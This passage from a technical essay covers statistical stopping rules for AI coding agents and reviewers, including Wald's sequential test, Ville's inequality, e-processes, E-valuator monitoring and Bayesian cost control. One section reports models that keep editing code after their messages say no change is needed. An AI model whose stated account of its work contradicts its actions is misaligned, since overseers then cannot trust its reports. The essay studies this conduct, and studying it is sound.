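| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 13.5% | +0.9 |

The first row comes from 386 new runs used to check the two-pass rule. The researchers had decided in advance to call the rule non-inferior, or not meaningfully worse, only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than two points. It didn't, so although the saving is well established, the rule may still be meaningfully worse. An earlier analysis had passed this check, but its scoring missed some of the agents' changes.

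The two-pass rule differs from a Wald test that has a lower boundary for acceptance. If the second pass comes from rerunning the same tests, it adds almost no evidence that the patch is correct. It does show that the agent retested a passing patch without changing it, which may be a sign that few further repairs will follow.

### Why stopping sometimes costs quality

Yang and colleagues split the effect of a stopping rule into three factors:

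change in share solved = −r × u × δ.

Here r is the share of runs the rule stops, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed the patch. The third factor, δ, is the net repair per change, the share of changed patches that go from incorrect to correct minus the share that go from correct to incorrect.

For the two-pass rule in SWE-agent, r was 88%, u was 40% and δ was 0.08. Their product is 0.028, a loss of 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, δwas 0.07, but the agent would have changed only 10% of the stopped patches, and the rule lost 0.3 points over all the runs. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18 because later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping increased the number of solved tasks.

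Net repair depends on the fix and break rates. According to the revision formula, one revision changes the probability of correctness by

(1 − b) × fix rate − b × break rate.

This expression equals δ if b is the share of correct patches among those the agent later changes, and the rates describe everything it does to them after that point. The same agent can therefore have a positive net repair when most patches are incorrect and a negative one when most are correct.

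A developer can measure r and u from ordinary logs, but estimating δ requires hidden tests or another reliable check. If agents rarely change the program after the proposed stopping point, the rule can't lower quality much, whatever δ is.

These runs had no separate reviewer, so the percentages don't carry over to a dialogue. A reviewer who reports a real bug could make later changes more frequent and more useful, and one who keeps raising false concerns could make δ negative. The decomposition and the replay method still apply, provided the developer saves every version and the stopping rule doesn't affect earlier messages. Telling both agents about a limit in advance could change those messages, so testing such a limit would require new dialogues.

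One experiment came closer to using a reviewer. At each passing test, a fresh copy of Qwen3.6-27B received the task, the patch and the test output, and decided whether to submit. It asked for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. Stopping at its first approval saved 14.0% of the cost, while the two-pass rule saved 20.8% on the same runs. Both had an estimated loss of 0.5 points. The coder was no better at recognising when it had finished, and chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of cases when asked directly.

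### Coders that never run out of changes

A coder may keep editing even when little is left to improve. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask Codex or Claude Code to refactor each of 60 small Java codebases ten times, without saying what to change. Most of the codebases were already clean reference solutions, but across five models, only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

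Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first turn. Later turns mainly added code and made its parts depend more on one another. In the algorithm programs, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 elements per codebase that it had added itself.

A turn without an edit didn't mean that the coder had finished, either. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unedited after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model. When the requests continued, it went on to change 6.7 times as many lines as the original programs contained. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which its messages appeared to say that no change was needed. A keyword search identified those messages, so some may not have been real refusals.

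The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, and the study measured the quality and quantity of code, not its correctness, so it gives no break rate. But a reviewer told to suggest a change in every round creates a similar situation, and the coder keeps producing new versions that nobody has reviewed. Letting the reviewer answer "no change needed", and ending the round there, would avoid many of these edits.

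### Choosing which version to keep

A stopping rule determines how many rounds to run, but the developer doesn't have to keep the latest version and can use a separate selection rule to choose among the existing ones. In Shrivastava's experiment, for instance, the answers scored highest more than a round before his rule stopped.

Reports of progress can hide this difference. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied 5,968 sequences in which older models wrote configuration files for cloud services and revised them up to five times. An automatic checker reported violations of security rules after each version. The best pass rate so far, which by definition can't fall, rose from 73% to 83%, but the pass rate of the current version fell slightly, from 83.4% after the fourth revision to 82.6% after the fifth.

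The dip is small, and how often such setbacks occur depends on how one counts them. At least one security check went from passing to failing in 13.8% of sequences, but in only 3.3% did a check go from passing for every resource it covered to failing for every one. A loop that always delivers its latest version may still deliver one that scores lower than an earlier version.

Yang and colleagues let each run finish. If the agent had changed a patch after it passed the agent's tests, and the tests never passed again, they went back to the last patch that had passed. This gained 0.3 points for Qwen3.6-27B in the 386 new runs, but 2.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose later changes did more damage. The method saves no money, because the agent still completes every run.

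The revision formula can also guide the choice. Suppose version three has passed five times, so the odds that it is correct are 32 to 1, and the coder then makes an optional change. The choice between versions three and four matters only if exactly one of them is correct. With a break rate of 0.05 and a fix rate of 0.2, the odds that the change broke a correct program rather than fixed an incorrect one are

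(32 × 0.05)/(1 × 0.2) = 8.

Each independent pass on version four halves the odds favoring version three. After three passes the two versions are equally likely to be correct, and a fourth pass makes version four the better choice. If the reviewer has found a real bug in version three, that version's earlier passes no longer matter and the developer should prefer version four.

Selecting a version by its verdict also risks keeping one that the reviewer passed by mistake. If all five versions are incorrect, there is again a 92% chance that the reviewer passes at least one, which the developer can then keep. The verdicts used to choose a version are therefore poor evidence for accepting it. It is safer to choose a version using the existing verdicts, freeze it, and run Wald's test on it with new verdicts.

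## Sequential tests that allow dependent observations

Freezing a program keeps the hypothesis fixed, but new verdicts on it can still depend on each other because they share a pass rate or because the reviewer has read a transcript. Wald's limit on wrong acceptances still holds if the test uses the true probability of the whole transcript under each hypothesis, and independence only makes that probability easier to calculate.

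### Ville's inequality

Multiplying the factors for all the messages, each conditioned on the earlier ones, gives the joint likelihood ratio. Suppose the program is incorrect. Given the transcript so far, the average factor for the next message is the sum, over all possible messages m, of

P(m | transcript, incorrect) × P(m | transcript, correct) / P(m | transcript, incorrect).

The probabilities for an incorrect program cancel, leaving the sum of the probabilities of all possible messages if the program is correct. This sum is 1, or less if some of those messages could never occur with an incorrect program. When it is 1, the next message does not change the ratio on average, so the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1.

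For example, in the intermediate case, where the reviewer's pass rate varies from program to program, an incorrect program that has passed once passes again with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.3. The factor is 0.9/0.7 for a pass and 0.1/0.3 for a fail, so the average weighted by these probabilities is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

In 1939, six years before Wald published his test, Jean Ville proved that a martingale of this kind rarely becomes large:

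P(the ratio ever reaches 1/alpha | program incorrect) ≤ alpha.

To prove the inequality, suppose the developer stops when the ratio first reaches 1/alpha, or after n messages if it hasn't. The average ratio at that point is still at most 1. The ratio is at least 1/alpha in the dialogues that reached 1/alpha and at least zero in the others, so the probability of reaching 1/alpha within n messages is at most alpha. This holds for every n, which gives the inequality.

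With alpha at 0.05, the developer accepts when the ratio reaches 20. For any single round, the 5% bound on the risk of a wrong acceptance follows from Markov's inequality, as Ramdas and Wang note in their textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). Ville's inequality extends the bound to all rounds at once, so the developer can check the ratio after every message and give up for any reason without raising that risk. An ordinary significance test repeated every round lacks this protection. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove a lower bound on how fast its errors accumulate. If each round has at least a 5% chance of a false alarm, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds is at least 63%.

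If a developer multiplies the separate likelihoods as if the verdicts were independent, the first step of the proof fails. In the intermediate case, multiplying by 2 for each pass and by 1/3 for each fail gives a product that averages 1.33 for incorrect programs after two verdicts and 6.1 after five.

### A valid test that may never decide

The joint ratio solves the problem of wrong acceptances in the intermediate case, but at a high price. With boundaries of 19 and 1/19 and no cap on verdicts, the two calculations give:

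| | Multiplying by 2 and 1/3 | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs accepted | about 32% | about 1.4% |
| Correct programs rejected | about 22% | about 0.6% |
| Correct programs accepted | about 78% | about 27.5% |
| Correct programs never decided | none | about 72% |
| Incorrect programs never decided | none | about 87% |

Almost all the acceptances in the right-hand column come after 314 consecutive passes. For most programs the test never stops, because repeated verdicts from one reviewer eventually stop adding evidence.

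The simple formula for the average length also fails, because it divides the total evidence needed by a constant drift, and here the drift depends on the transcript. For a correct program, the first verdict adds 0.335 to the log-likelihood ratio on average, but a verdict that follows one pass adds only 0.116.

For dependent data, Lai's 1981 near-optimality result takes the place of the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem. *Change, dependence, and discovery* sets out its conditions. Divide the log-likelihood ratio by the number of observations. The result must settle at a positive constant if the program is correct and at a negative one if it is incorrect. It must also settle quickly enough that the last time it strays from the constant by more than any given margin has a finite average. Without this second requirement, rare dialogues could last so long that the average length is infinite. When both hold,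 and the error rates are very small, the average length for a correct program is approximately

ln(1/alpha)/(long-run drift),

and no test with the same error rates can do much better.

A reviewer that copies its previous verdict half the time meets these conditions, because independent draws keep interrupting the copying. Its long-run drift for a correct program is 0.114, about a third of the independent reviewer's. This kind of dependence slows the test but leaves it usable. With both error rates at 0.1%, the approximation gives 61 verdicts, compared with 21 for independent ones.

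Later work by Tartakovsky, including a book with Nikiforov and Basseville, extends Lai's theorem to cases where evidence does not grow in proportion to the number of observations. If evidence grew with the square root of that number, the test would still be nearly optimal, but its length would grow with the square of ln(1/alpha). *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (Tartakovsky, 2024) sets conditions for its tests that rule out logarithmic growth. In the intermediate case, evidence grows only logarithmically even for a program that never fails, so doubling the ratio takes nearly six times as many straight passes. If the program sometimes fails, the evidence stops growing.

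### E-processes

Ville's inequality as stated covers a simple hypothesis, which specifies a single distribution, but incorrect programs differ in how often they pass. An e-process extends the bound to all of them. It is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution the hypothesis allows. If a developer accepts a program only when the e-process reaches 1/alpha, the chance of accepting any given incorrect program is at most alpha.

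*A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check. For each distribution in the hypothesis, there must be a martingale that starts at 1 and never falls below the e-process. The martingale can differ between distributions.

The generalised likelihood ratio described earlier is an e-process by this definition, because its best-fitting denominator keeps it at or below the martingale for the program's actual pass rate. For example, the developer could choose the denominator from three pass rates: 10% for syntax errors, 40% for misread specifications and 70% for missed edge cases.

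An e-process can rise on average from one step to the next even when the program is incorrect. In this example, the e-process measures evidence for correctness and is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, after one fail. If the program misses an edge case, the average after a second verdict is 0.48, more than double. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that e-processes in general needn't follow the step-by-step rule for martingales. The error limit still holds because the e-process stays below its martingale, which is 0.67 after the fail.

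The numerator can also adapt, in case correct programs don't all pass 80% of the time. Tartakovsky describes a method, going back to Robbins and Siegmund, that estimates the rate from the earlier verdicts alone and uses the estimate for the next one. One possible estimate is

(passes so far + 4)/(verdicts so far + 5),

which starts at 80% and rises with each pass. With the same denominator as before, the e-process reaches 20 after 13 straight passes, compared with 23 if the numerator stays at 80%. The limit on wrong acceptances doesn't change, because the numerator is still a genuine probability for the whole sequence. Using the current verdict in its own estimate would break the guarantee.

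Developers who can't choose between two e-processes can average them, since the average is also an e-process. Huang and colleagues average over a grid of bet sizes when searching for a model's most common answer. Their average is always at least as large as the best e-process in the grid divided by the number of bet sizes.

### E-valuator

These tests require the probability of a transcript, which nobody can write down for real agents, so the developer has to estimate the likelihood ratio from past runs. An estimated ratio can average more than 1 for incorrect programs, in which case Ville's inequality no longer limits how often the test accepts them.

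*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) allows for dependence within a run by treating the whole run as a single observation. A verifier scores an agent's work after every step. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same source.

E-valuator's null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, the reverse of H0 here. The method splits a set of labelled past runs in two. On the first half, it trains a simple classifier for each step to predict from all the scores so far whether the run will fail. Dividing the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives an estimate of the ratio between the two joint probabilities. On the second half, it records each successful run's highest ratio and sets the threshold near the top of these maxima.

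A successful run triggers a false alarm exactly when the maximum of its estimated ratio exceeds the threshold. The guarantee therefore depends only on the distribution of this maximum across successful runs. A badly estimated ratio makes the method miss more failures, but doesn't raise false alarms above the allowed rate. The calibration sample could still be unrepresentative. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that estimation therefore weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds with high probability over that sample.

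The experiments covered three agents and six datasets of mathematics problems and general questions, none of them about code. False alarms stayed within the limit on every dataset. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the results at a limit of 40% were:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with Ville's threshold, randomised at the last step | 41% | 84% |
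| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Ville's threshold exceeded the limit only slightly on this dataset, but it also failed on three others. Calibrating the raw score kept false alarms low but missed most failures, so the estimated ratio clearly helps.

On the MATH benchmark, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, as accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. It therefore used almost as many tokens per correct answer as before. In the best case that Sadhuka and colleagues report, 80% of the tokens preserved 90% of the accuracy, which is about 11% fewer tokens per correct answer. On average, the verifiers ranked a successful run above a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time, which limits what any rule could achieve with their scores.

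### Limiting wrong acceptances instead

E-valuator limits how often a developer abandons a good run, but a run that finishes without an alarm may still have failed. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that developers who worry more about missed failures swap the two hypotheses. The ratio then measures evidence of success, and a threshold set from the maximum ratio in each failing run limits how often the developer accepts a failed run.

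The number of failing runs needed has a simple lower limit. Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of failing runs to cross the threshold, with 95% confidence in the calibration. The most cautious choice is the highest maximum among n failing runs. It is too low only if all n maxima fall in the bottom 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4.

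The developer needs at least 59 failing runs, because with fewer the method never accepts anything. With 93, the threshold can safely be set at the second-highest maximum, which is lower, so the method accepts more often. A limit of 1% requires 299 failing runs.

Those runs cover only the threshold, and training the classifiers takes more. If the coder succeeds 96% of the time, as Qwen3-Coder did on HumanEvalFix, a developer would need to log about 1,475 runs to collect 59 failures.

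Swapping the hypotheses isn't quite enough for a coding dialogue, because the label describes the finished run. A high ratio in round three suggests that the dialogue will end with a correct program, but the third program may still be wrong. A developer who wants to stop at that point can run the hidden tests on every version in the logged dialogues and record, for each dialogue, the highest ratio reached while the current program was incorrect, or zero if every version was correct. A threshold based on these maxima limits the share of all dialogues in which the rule accepts an incorrect program. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts a program in half of the dialogues, up to 10% of the accepted programs could be incorrect.

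Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, handle changing candidates by testing each one as a separate hypothesis and comparing its estimated ratio with those of incorrect candidates logged at the same round. Suppose the log has nine incorrect programs with a ratio of 1 each, and the new program has a ratio of 6. The new program's share of the total is 6/15, and multiplying that by the number of programs, ten, gives an evidence value of 4. If the new program is incorrect, it is interchangeable with the other nine, so its share averages one tenth and its evidence value averages 1. The average is 1 even if the estimated ratios are inaccurate, provided the estimation treats all ten programs alike.

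This method again needs a lot of data. Splitting an alpha of 5% equally over ten rounds gives a threshold of 200 in each round. The evidence value can't exceed the number of programs compared, so no program could be accepted without at least 199 logged failures at that round. Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to relax the threshold safely. In a simulation with a 10% error target, an average of 8.2% of runs ended with a wrong acceptance. Their realistic test was on protein design, so how well the method works for code is still unknown.

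Cho and Sun tested their method on code. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote ten successive programs for each task in the benchmark MBPP+. The stopping rule used the results of 30 visible tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. Their null hypothesis is that the system cannot solve the task, so the hypothesis stays the same while the programs change. Cho and Sun collected 170 incorrect programs with high visible scores and converted each new score into a factor based on its rank among their scores. The rule accepts a program when the product of the factors reaches 1/alpha.

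With alpha at 10%, the rule accepted no programs on the 30 tasks that the model never solved. On the 148 tasks that the model solved at least once, the rule accepted a program 77% of the time, and every accepted program was correct. A rule that waited for a high, stable score accepted a wrong program on 23% of the unsolved tasks. Zero errors in 30 tasks is encouraging, but a true error rate of 9% could also produce that result.

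The guarantee also assumes that, whatever the earlier scores were, the next score on an unsolvable task tends to be no higher than a random draw from the 170 failures. Coding dialogues can easily violate this assumption. Only 24 of the failures (14%) passed all 30 visible tests, but a coder that has settled on an incorrect program that passes them all will almost certainly get a perfect score again. Each perfect score multiplies the evidence by 1.56, so six in a row are enough for acceptance. On one task, the model's incorrect programs passed 29 of the 30 visible tests in all ten rounds, and the evidence rose to 5.5. Four more rounds would have taken it past 10 and led to a wrong acceptance, but the cap ended the dialogue first.

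### When new dialogues differ from the old ones

Every guarantee based on past runs requires new runs to come from the same source, so a new coder, task or prompt can make a threshold unreliable, just as it can a measured pass rate. For example, a threshold may let through 5% of the old coder's failing runs, but a new coder may introduce a bug that always gets past it. If that bug accounts for a tenth of the new coder's failures and the threshold still lets through 5% of the rest, it lets through 14.5% in total, and collecting more runs from the old coder wouldn't correct this.

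A threshold set from short runs is too low for long ones, because the maximum over 20 rounds tends to be higher than the maximum over five. A threshold set from logs of dialogues that an earlier stopping rule cut short is too low for the same reason.

Cho and Sun work out how fast small differences accumulate for a test that multiplies evidence round by round. If no factor exceeds M, and the distribution behind the factors shifts by at most ε in each round (measured as the largest change in any event's probability), the chance of a wrong acceptance within T rounds is at most

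alpha × (1 + Mε)^T.

With M = 2 and ε = 0.05, a 5% limit rises to 13% after ten rounds. After 30 rounds it reaches 87%, which is too loose to be useful.

Hegazy and colleagues list the need for matching runs as a limitation of their method, and leave extending it to changing conditions as an open problem. A developer can check a threshold by letting some new dialogues run to the end and applying the hidden tests. If the rule would have accepted none of 59 new failing runs, the developer can again be 95% confident that it accepts at most 5% of such runs, as long as the coder and its tasks stay the same.

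## The value and cost of another round

After any message, the developer can ask the reviewer for another verdict, have the coder revise the program, run tests, submit the program or give up. The best choice depends on what each option costs and what it is likely to change, so reliable error limits on Wald's test aren't enough to determine whether another verdict is worth its cost.

### Wald's problem with prices

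Suppose that accepting an incorrect program costs 100 units, rejecting a correct one also costs 100, and each verdict costs c. If b is the probability that the program is correct, accepting it now loses 100(1 − b) on average, and rejecting it loses 100b. Let J(b) be the expected total loss of a developer who makes the best choice at every stage. Then

J(b) = min{100(1 − b), 100b, c + average of J(b′)},

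where b′ is the probability after the next verdict. J appears on both sides because the developer can keep asking after that verdict. Equations of this form are called Bellman equations.

In the standard example with a prior of 50%, deciding at once loses 50 units on average. After one verdict, the developer accepts if the probability has risen to 67% or rejects if it has fallen to 25%, and the average loss falls to 30 units. The first verdict therefore reduces the expected loss by 20 units, before subtracting its cost, even if the developer asks for no others. This reduction is called the value of information.

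QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that the best rule has two thresholds. The developer rejects the program when b is at or below the lower threshold, accepts it when b is at or above the upper one, and otherwise asks again. Because the odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, this is Wald's sequential probability ratio test with boundaries set by the prior, the losses and the cost of a verdict instead of by alpha and beta. If a verdict costs 50 units or more, asking is never worthwhile here, because even a perfect answer could reduce the expected loss by at most 50.

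The optimality proof by Wald and Wolfowitz uses the fact that every Wald test is the best rule for some choice of the losses assigned to errors and to observations. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) treats a more general problem with several possible final actions. The method starts at the last permitted observation, where the only question is which action to take, and works backwards one observation at a time.

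A developer who runs out of money after six verdicts can still use the resulting probability. Parmigiani (2012) points out in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that the best final decision in a Bayesian analysis doesn't depend on the rule that ended the sampling. Wald's error rates do depend on that rule, as the earlier example of a cap at ten verdicts showed.

### Looking more than one verdict ahead

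The dialogue can end too soon if the developer requests another verdict only when that verdict alone would reduce the expected loss by more than it adds. Take the same losses, a further loss of 1 unit per verdict, and a program with an 80% chance of being correct. Accepting the program now loses 20 units on average. A pass would confirm that decision, and a fail would lower the probability only to 57%, so the developer would accept either way and the next verdict has no value by itself.

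The developer could also plan to ask a second time if the first verdict is a fail, and to reject the program after two fails. The probability that the program is correct and fails twice is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the probability that it is incorrect and fails twice is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. On average, rejecting after two fails saves 7.2 units when the program is incorrect and loses 3.2 when it is correct, for a net saving of 4. The plan uses an average of 1.28 verdicts at one unit each, so it is 2.72 units better than accepting at once.

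This gain depends on the verdicts being independent. In the earlier intermediate case, where pass rates vary between programs, a second fail multiplies the odds by 0.75 instead of 1/3. Two fails then bring the probability to exactly 50%, where accepting and rejecting are equally good, so the plan saves nothing and still costs 1.28 units.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) calls the shortcut's estimate the myopic value of a computation. The dynamic value also includes the later choices that the computation makes possible, and it is best to stop exactly when no available computation has a dynamic value above its cost. Calculating the dynamic value soon becomes impractical because it means considering every sequence of observations that could follow. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that designers of expert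 systems therefore usually assumed there would be only one more test. The paper proposes approximating the value of a long series of tests from the statistical behaviour of large samples.

*Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that stopping is the best choice if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that could still arise. The example doesn't meet this condition because, after one fail, another verdict is worth 14.3 units.

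The same work uses this result to limit how many trials can be worthwhile. Suppose a developer can give the next task to a coder that solves a known share λ of tasks, or to a new coder whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each trial of the new coder costs a fraction c of the value of a solved task. Under the best policy, the developer then runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials. If c is 1%, this limit is 22 trials when the known coder solves half of its tasks and 6 when it solves 90%.

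### A controller for coding agents

In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou and colleagues apply this reasoning to programs that change. Their controller tracks the probability b that the current program is correct, and chooses between revising the program, running one of three inexpensive checks, verifying the program and stopping. Verification means running the decisive tests, which is the only way to earn the 100 units for a correct program. They used two sets of prices:

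| Action | Slow verification | Fast verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 90 | 5 |
| Revise the program | 10 | 10 |
| Check the syntax | 1 | 1 |
| Run the public tests | 2 | 1 |
| Ask a language-model reviewer | 5 | 1 |

Verifying is worth 100b minus its price, and stopping is worth zero. A check or a revision is worth the average value of the situations that could follow, minus its price. The earlier formula with fix and break rates gives the new probability after a revision.

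In the earlier example, verifying a program with an 80% chance of being correct lost 10 units on average at the slow price. Suppose the developer first runs public tests that pass 95% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones, and verifies only after a pass. The developer then verifies 77% of all programs, and 76% of all programs are both verified and correct. The average result is 76 − 0.77 × 90 − 2 = 4.7 units. The reviewer from the standard example doesn't help, because a pass raises the probability to only 89%, just short of the 90% at which verification breaks even. Waiting for two or three passes would lose more units on reviews than it gained.

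Papamarkou and colleagues tested two controllers with six models as coders on nine benchmarks. They estimated pass rates and other quantities from three quarters of the tasks and compared policies on the rest. One controller, the greedy one, looks one step ahead and assumes that verification comes next. It also assumes that every revised program succeeds at the benchmark's overall rate, whatever happened to the previous version. The other controller plans three steps ahead and uses measured fix and break rates.

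On the middle tier of LiveCodeBench, for four of the six coders, the greedy controller did 16 to 19 units worse per task than verifying every program, while the three-step controller did about 2 units better. The greedy controller probably requested too many new programs, because a coder that has just failed a task is less likely than average to solve it on the next try. Writing three programs at the start and keeping the best also lost 11 to 18 units with these coders.

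### When each policy wins

To map out which policy is best, Papamarkou and colleagues varied the price of verification and the value of a correct program over 7,020 combinations of prices, coders and benchmarks. They found three broad regimes:

| Price of verification, as a share of a correct program's value | Policy that usually won |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Verify every program |
| About 10% to 100% | Verify only programs that pass the public tests |
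| About 100% or more | Bayesian control |

When verification costs very little, a check costs about as much as the verification it might avoid, and it may wrongly screen out a correct program. At moderate verification costs, the public tests are often accurate enough to settle the decision, and a reviewer's opinion rarely changes it. The boundaries between these cost ranges also depend on the prior probability that a program is correct. On the hard tier of LiveCodeBench, where few programs are correct, Bayesian control already led when verification cost about 20% of a correct program's value.

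Papamarkou and colleagues attribute the controller's wins at high verification costs to its ability to combine evidence from several imperfect checks. Their equations suggest a simpler explanation. If verification costs as much as a correct program is worth, verifying even a program that is certain to be correct yields no net gain. The best policy is then to stop immediately, without gathering evidence.

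On SWE-Bench Lite, where verification cost 90 units, about 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's programs were correct. Verifying every program would therefore lose about 69 units per task, and stopping immediately would avoid that loss. Both controllers beat the policy of always verifying by 67.3 units on the held-out tasks, but the comparison included no policy that always stopped, so it can't show that the controllers gained anything from the checks. Avoiding verification that loses on average is still useful, but a developer could do that by comparing the prior probability that a program is correct with the verification cost.

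The three-step controller could save less when verification was fast. On the three tiers of LiveCodeBench, its advantage over verifying everything ranged from −2.6 to 4.0 units.

Measured running times further weaken the case for a reviewer on these short tasks. On the hard tier of LiveCodeBench, the full hidden tests took a median of 0.3 seconds, while a language-model review took 1.7 seconds, so a developer who has the tests is better off running them. Some SWE-Bench repositories have test suites that take around 11 minutes, and there a quick review could save time overall if it avoided enough of those runs.

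### The price of giving up

The same accounting applies to the stopping rules that Yang and colleagues tested on software repairs. With the savings and losses measured in their new runs, the two-pass rule pays if

0.010 × value of a solved task < 0.228 × cost of a run,

that is, if a solved task is worth less than about 23 times the cost of a run. If the true loss were two points, the limit would be about 11 times. For many professional repairs, the value is probably well above either figure, and letting the agent continue would be the better choice.

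Yang and colleagues also calculated how much a rule with access to the hidden tests could have saved without solving fewer tasks. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it could have saved 75% of the cost, with 39 percentage points coming from submitting each patch as soon as it was correct and 36 from abandoning the runs that never succeeded. No real agent has this information, but recognising hopeless tasks could save almost as much as recognising finished ones.

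### Which checks are informative

Papamarkou and colleagues measured the gap between the pass rates for correct and incorrect programs for the public tests as well as for the reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5. A gap of 1 means the check is always right, and a gap of zero means it says nothing about correctness. Across the six coders, the gaps were:

| Benchmark | Public tests | Language-model reviewer |
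|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, all three tiers | 0.70 to 0.99 | −0.10 to 0.67 |
| MBPP+ | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.44 |
| HumanEvalFix | 0.36 to 0.98 | 0.71 to 0.97 |

On LiveCodeBench, the reviewer's gap was below 0.3 in 12 of the 18 combinations of coder and tier, and negative in six of those. The reviewer was a small model that saw the task and the code change and answered with a single word. A stronger reviewer allowed to explain its answer might do much better. The public tests also had an advantage on some benchmarks because they closely resembled the hidden tests.

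The reviewer was far better at judging bug fixes. On HumanEvalFix its gap was large for every coder, and on the CodeContests repair tasks its gap for GPT-5 mini's programs was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the public tests. On MBPP+, it was more informative than the public tests for half of the coders. A developer therefore can't assume that running tests is better than reading the code, particularly when the tests cover little of the required behaviour.

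Two checks can have the same gap between their pass rates for correct and incorrect programs but differ in how much a pass raises the odds that a program is correct. A pass multiplies those odds by 3.4 if the check passes 99% of correct programs and 29% of incorrect ones, and by 71 if it passes 71% of correct programs and 1% of incorrect ones.

The controller also multiplies the factors from different checks as if they were conditionally independent. The earlier reviewer rejects the half of incorrect programs that crash but can't distinguish the other half from correct ones. If the public tests also fail only the programs that crash, a pass on either check alone doubles the odds that a program is correct, and the controller would multiply the odds by four after two passes. The true factor is two, because both checks rule out the same programs.

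Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge this problem and suggest raising each factor to a power below 1 (tempering). With a power of 0.5, five passes from the reviewer in the standard example give a ratio of 5.7 instead of 32. That is much closer to the true ratio in the intermediate case, which is 3.7. But the tempered ratio would cross the boundary of 19 after nine passes, while the true ratio needs 314 passes. Tempering slows the growth of false confidence but does not limit it. Other remedies in *Position* include modelling the error that the verdicts share, which addresses the cause more directly but requires more data.

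An overconfident probability can still rank programs well. On the hard tier of LiveCodeBench, Papamarkou and colleagues used the controller's belief to identify the programs most likely to be wrong. The belief scored 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.75 for the plain success rate of the checks. On the middle tier, the belief did slightly worse than the success rate, at 0.82 against 0.84. A developer could use this ranking to decide which programs to test first, even without trusting the exact probabilities.

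### Why running the program can add evidence

After two agents have read the program and each other's messages, they may have little left to tell each other. If both have misread the code in the same way, another round may only make them more confident in the mistake. Running the program can give them new evidence, because its output doesn't depend on how either agent read the code.

In the earlier question-mark task, the agreed program would have returned "impossible" for "ab??e", which has a valid answer. Both agents could check this, and the error would have reduced the likelihood ratio to zero, however many approvals came before.

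An output is evidence only when someone can tell whether it is right. The experiment on tests written after reading the code showed that an agent may take the expected output from the program it is checking. Repeating an input also adds almost no evidence if the program always behaves the same way. To keep learning, the tester needs new inputs and an independent way to judge the results.

### Testing with random inputs

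The developer can draw new inputs at random from those the program will receive in use. If the failure rate, the probability of a wrong output on such an input, is p, the program passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05. This takes 299 tests, all passed, the same number as in the earlier calculation for failing runs. A correct program is 20.2 times as likely to pass all 299 as a program that fails on exactly 1% of inputs, so this result also meets the stricter boundary of 20 for Wald's test.

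Testing stops at the first failure, so bad programs usually need far fewer tests. A program that fails 40% of the time takes 2.5 tests on average, and one that fails 1% of the time takes about 95.

Random testing can expose a bug that a reviewer would never notice in repeated reviews. If outputs are judged reliably, a correct program passes every test, and a program that fails on any inputs it can receive has a pass rate below 100%, so enough tests will expose it. This may take a very long time. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 299 random tests with probability 97%.

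How strongly 299 passes support correctness therefore depends on how many incorrect programs fail this rarely. If the failure rates of incorrect programs were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their average chance of passing n tests would be 1/(n + 1), and 299 passes would give a likelihood ratio of 300. After several rounds of review, however, most remaining bugs probably cause failures only rarely, which would make the true ratio lower.

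The test inputs have to be representative of real requests. If 2% of real requests involve a leap day and the random generator never produces one, a program that fails on every leap day can pass any number of tests.

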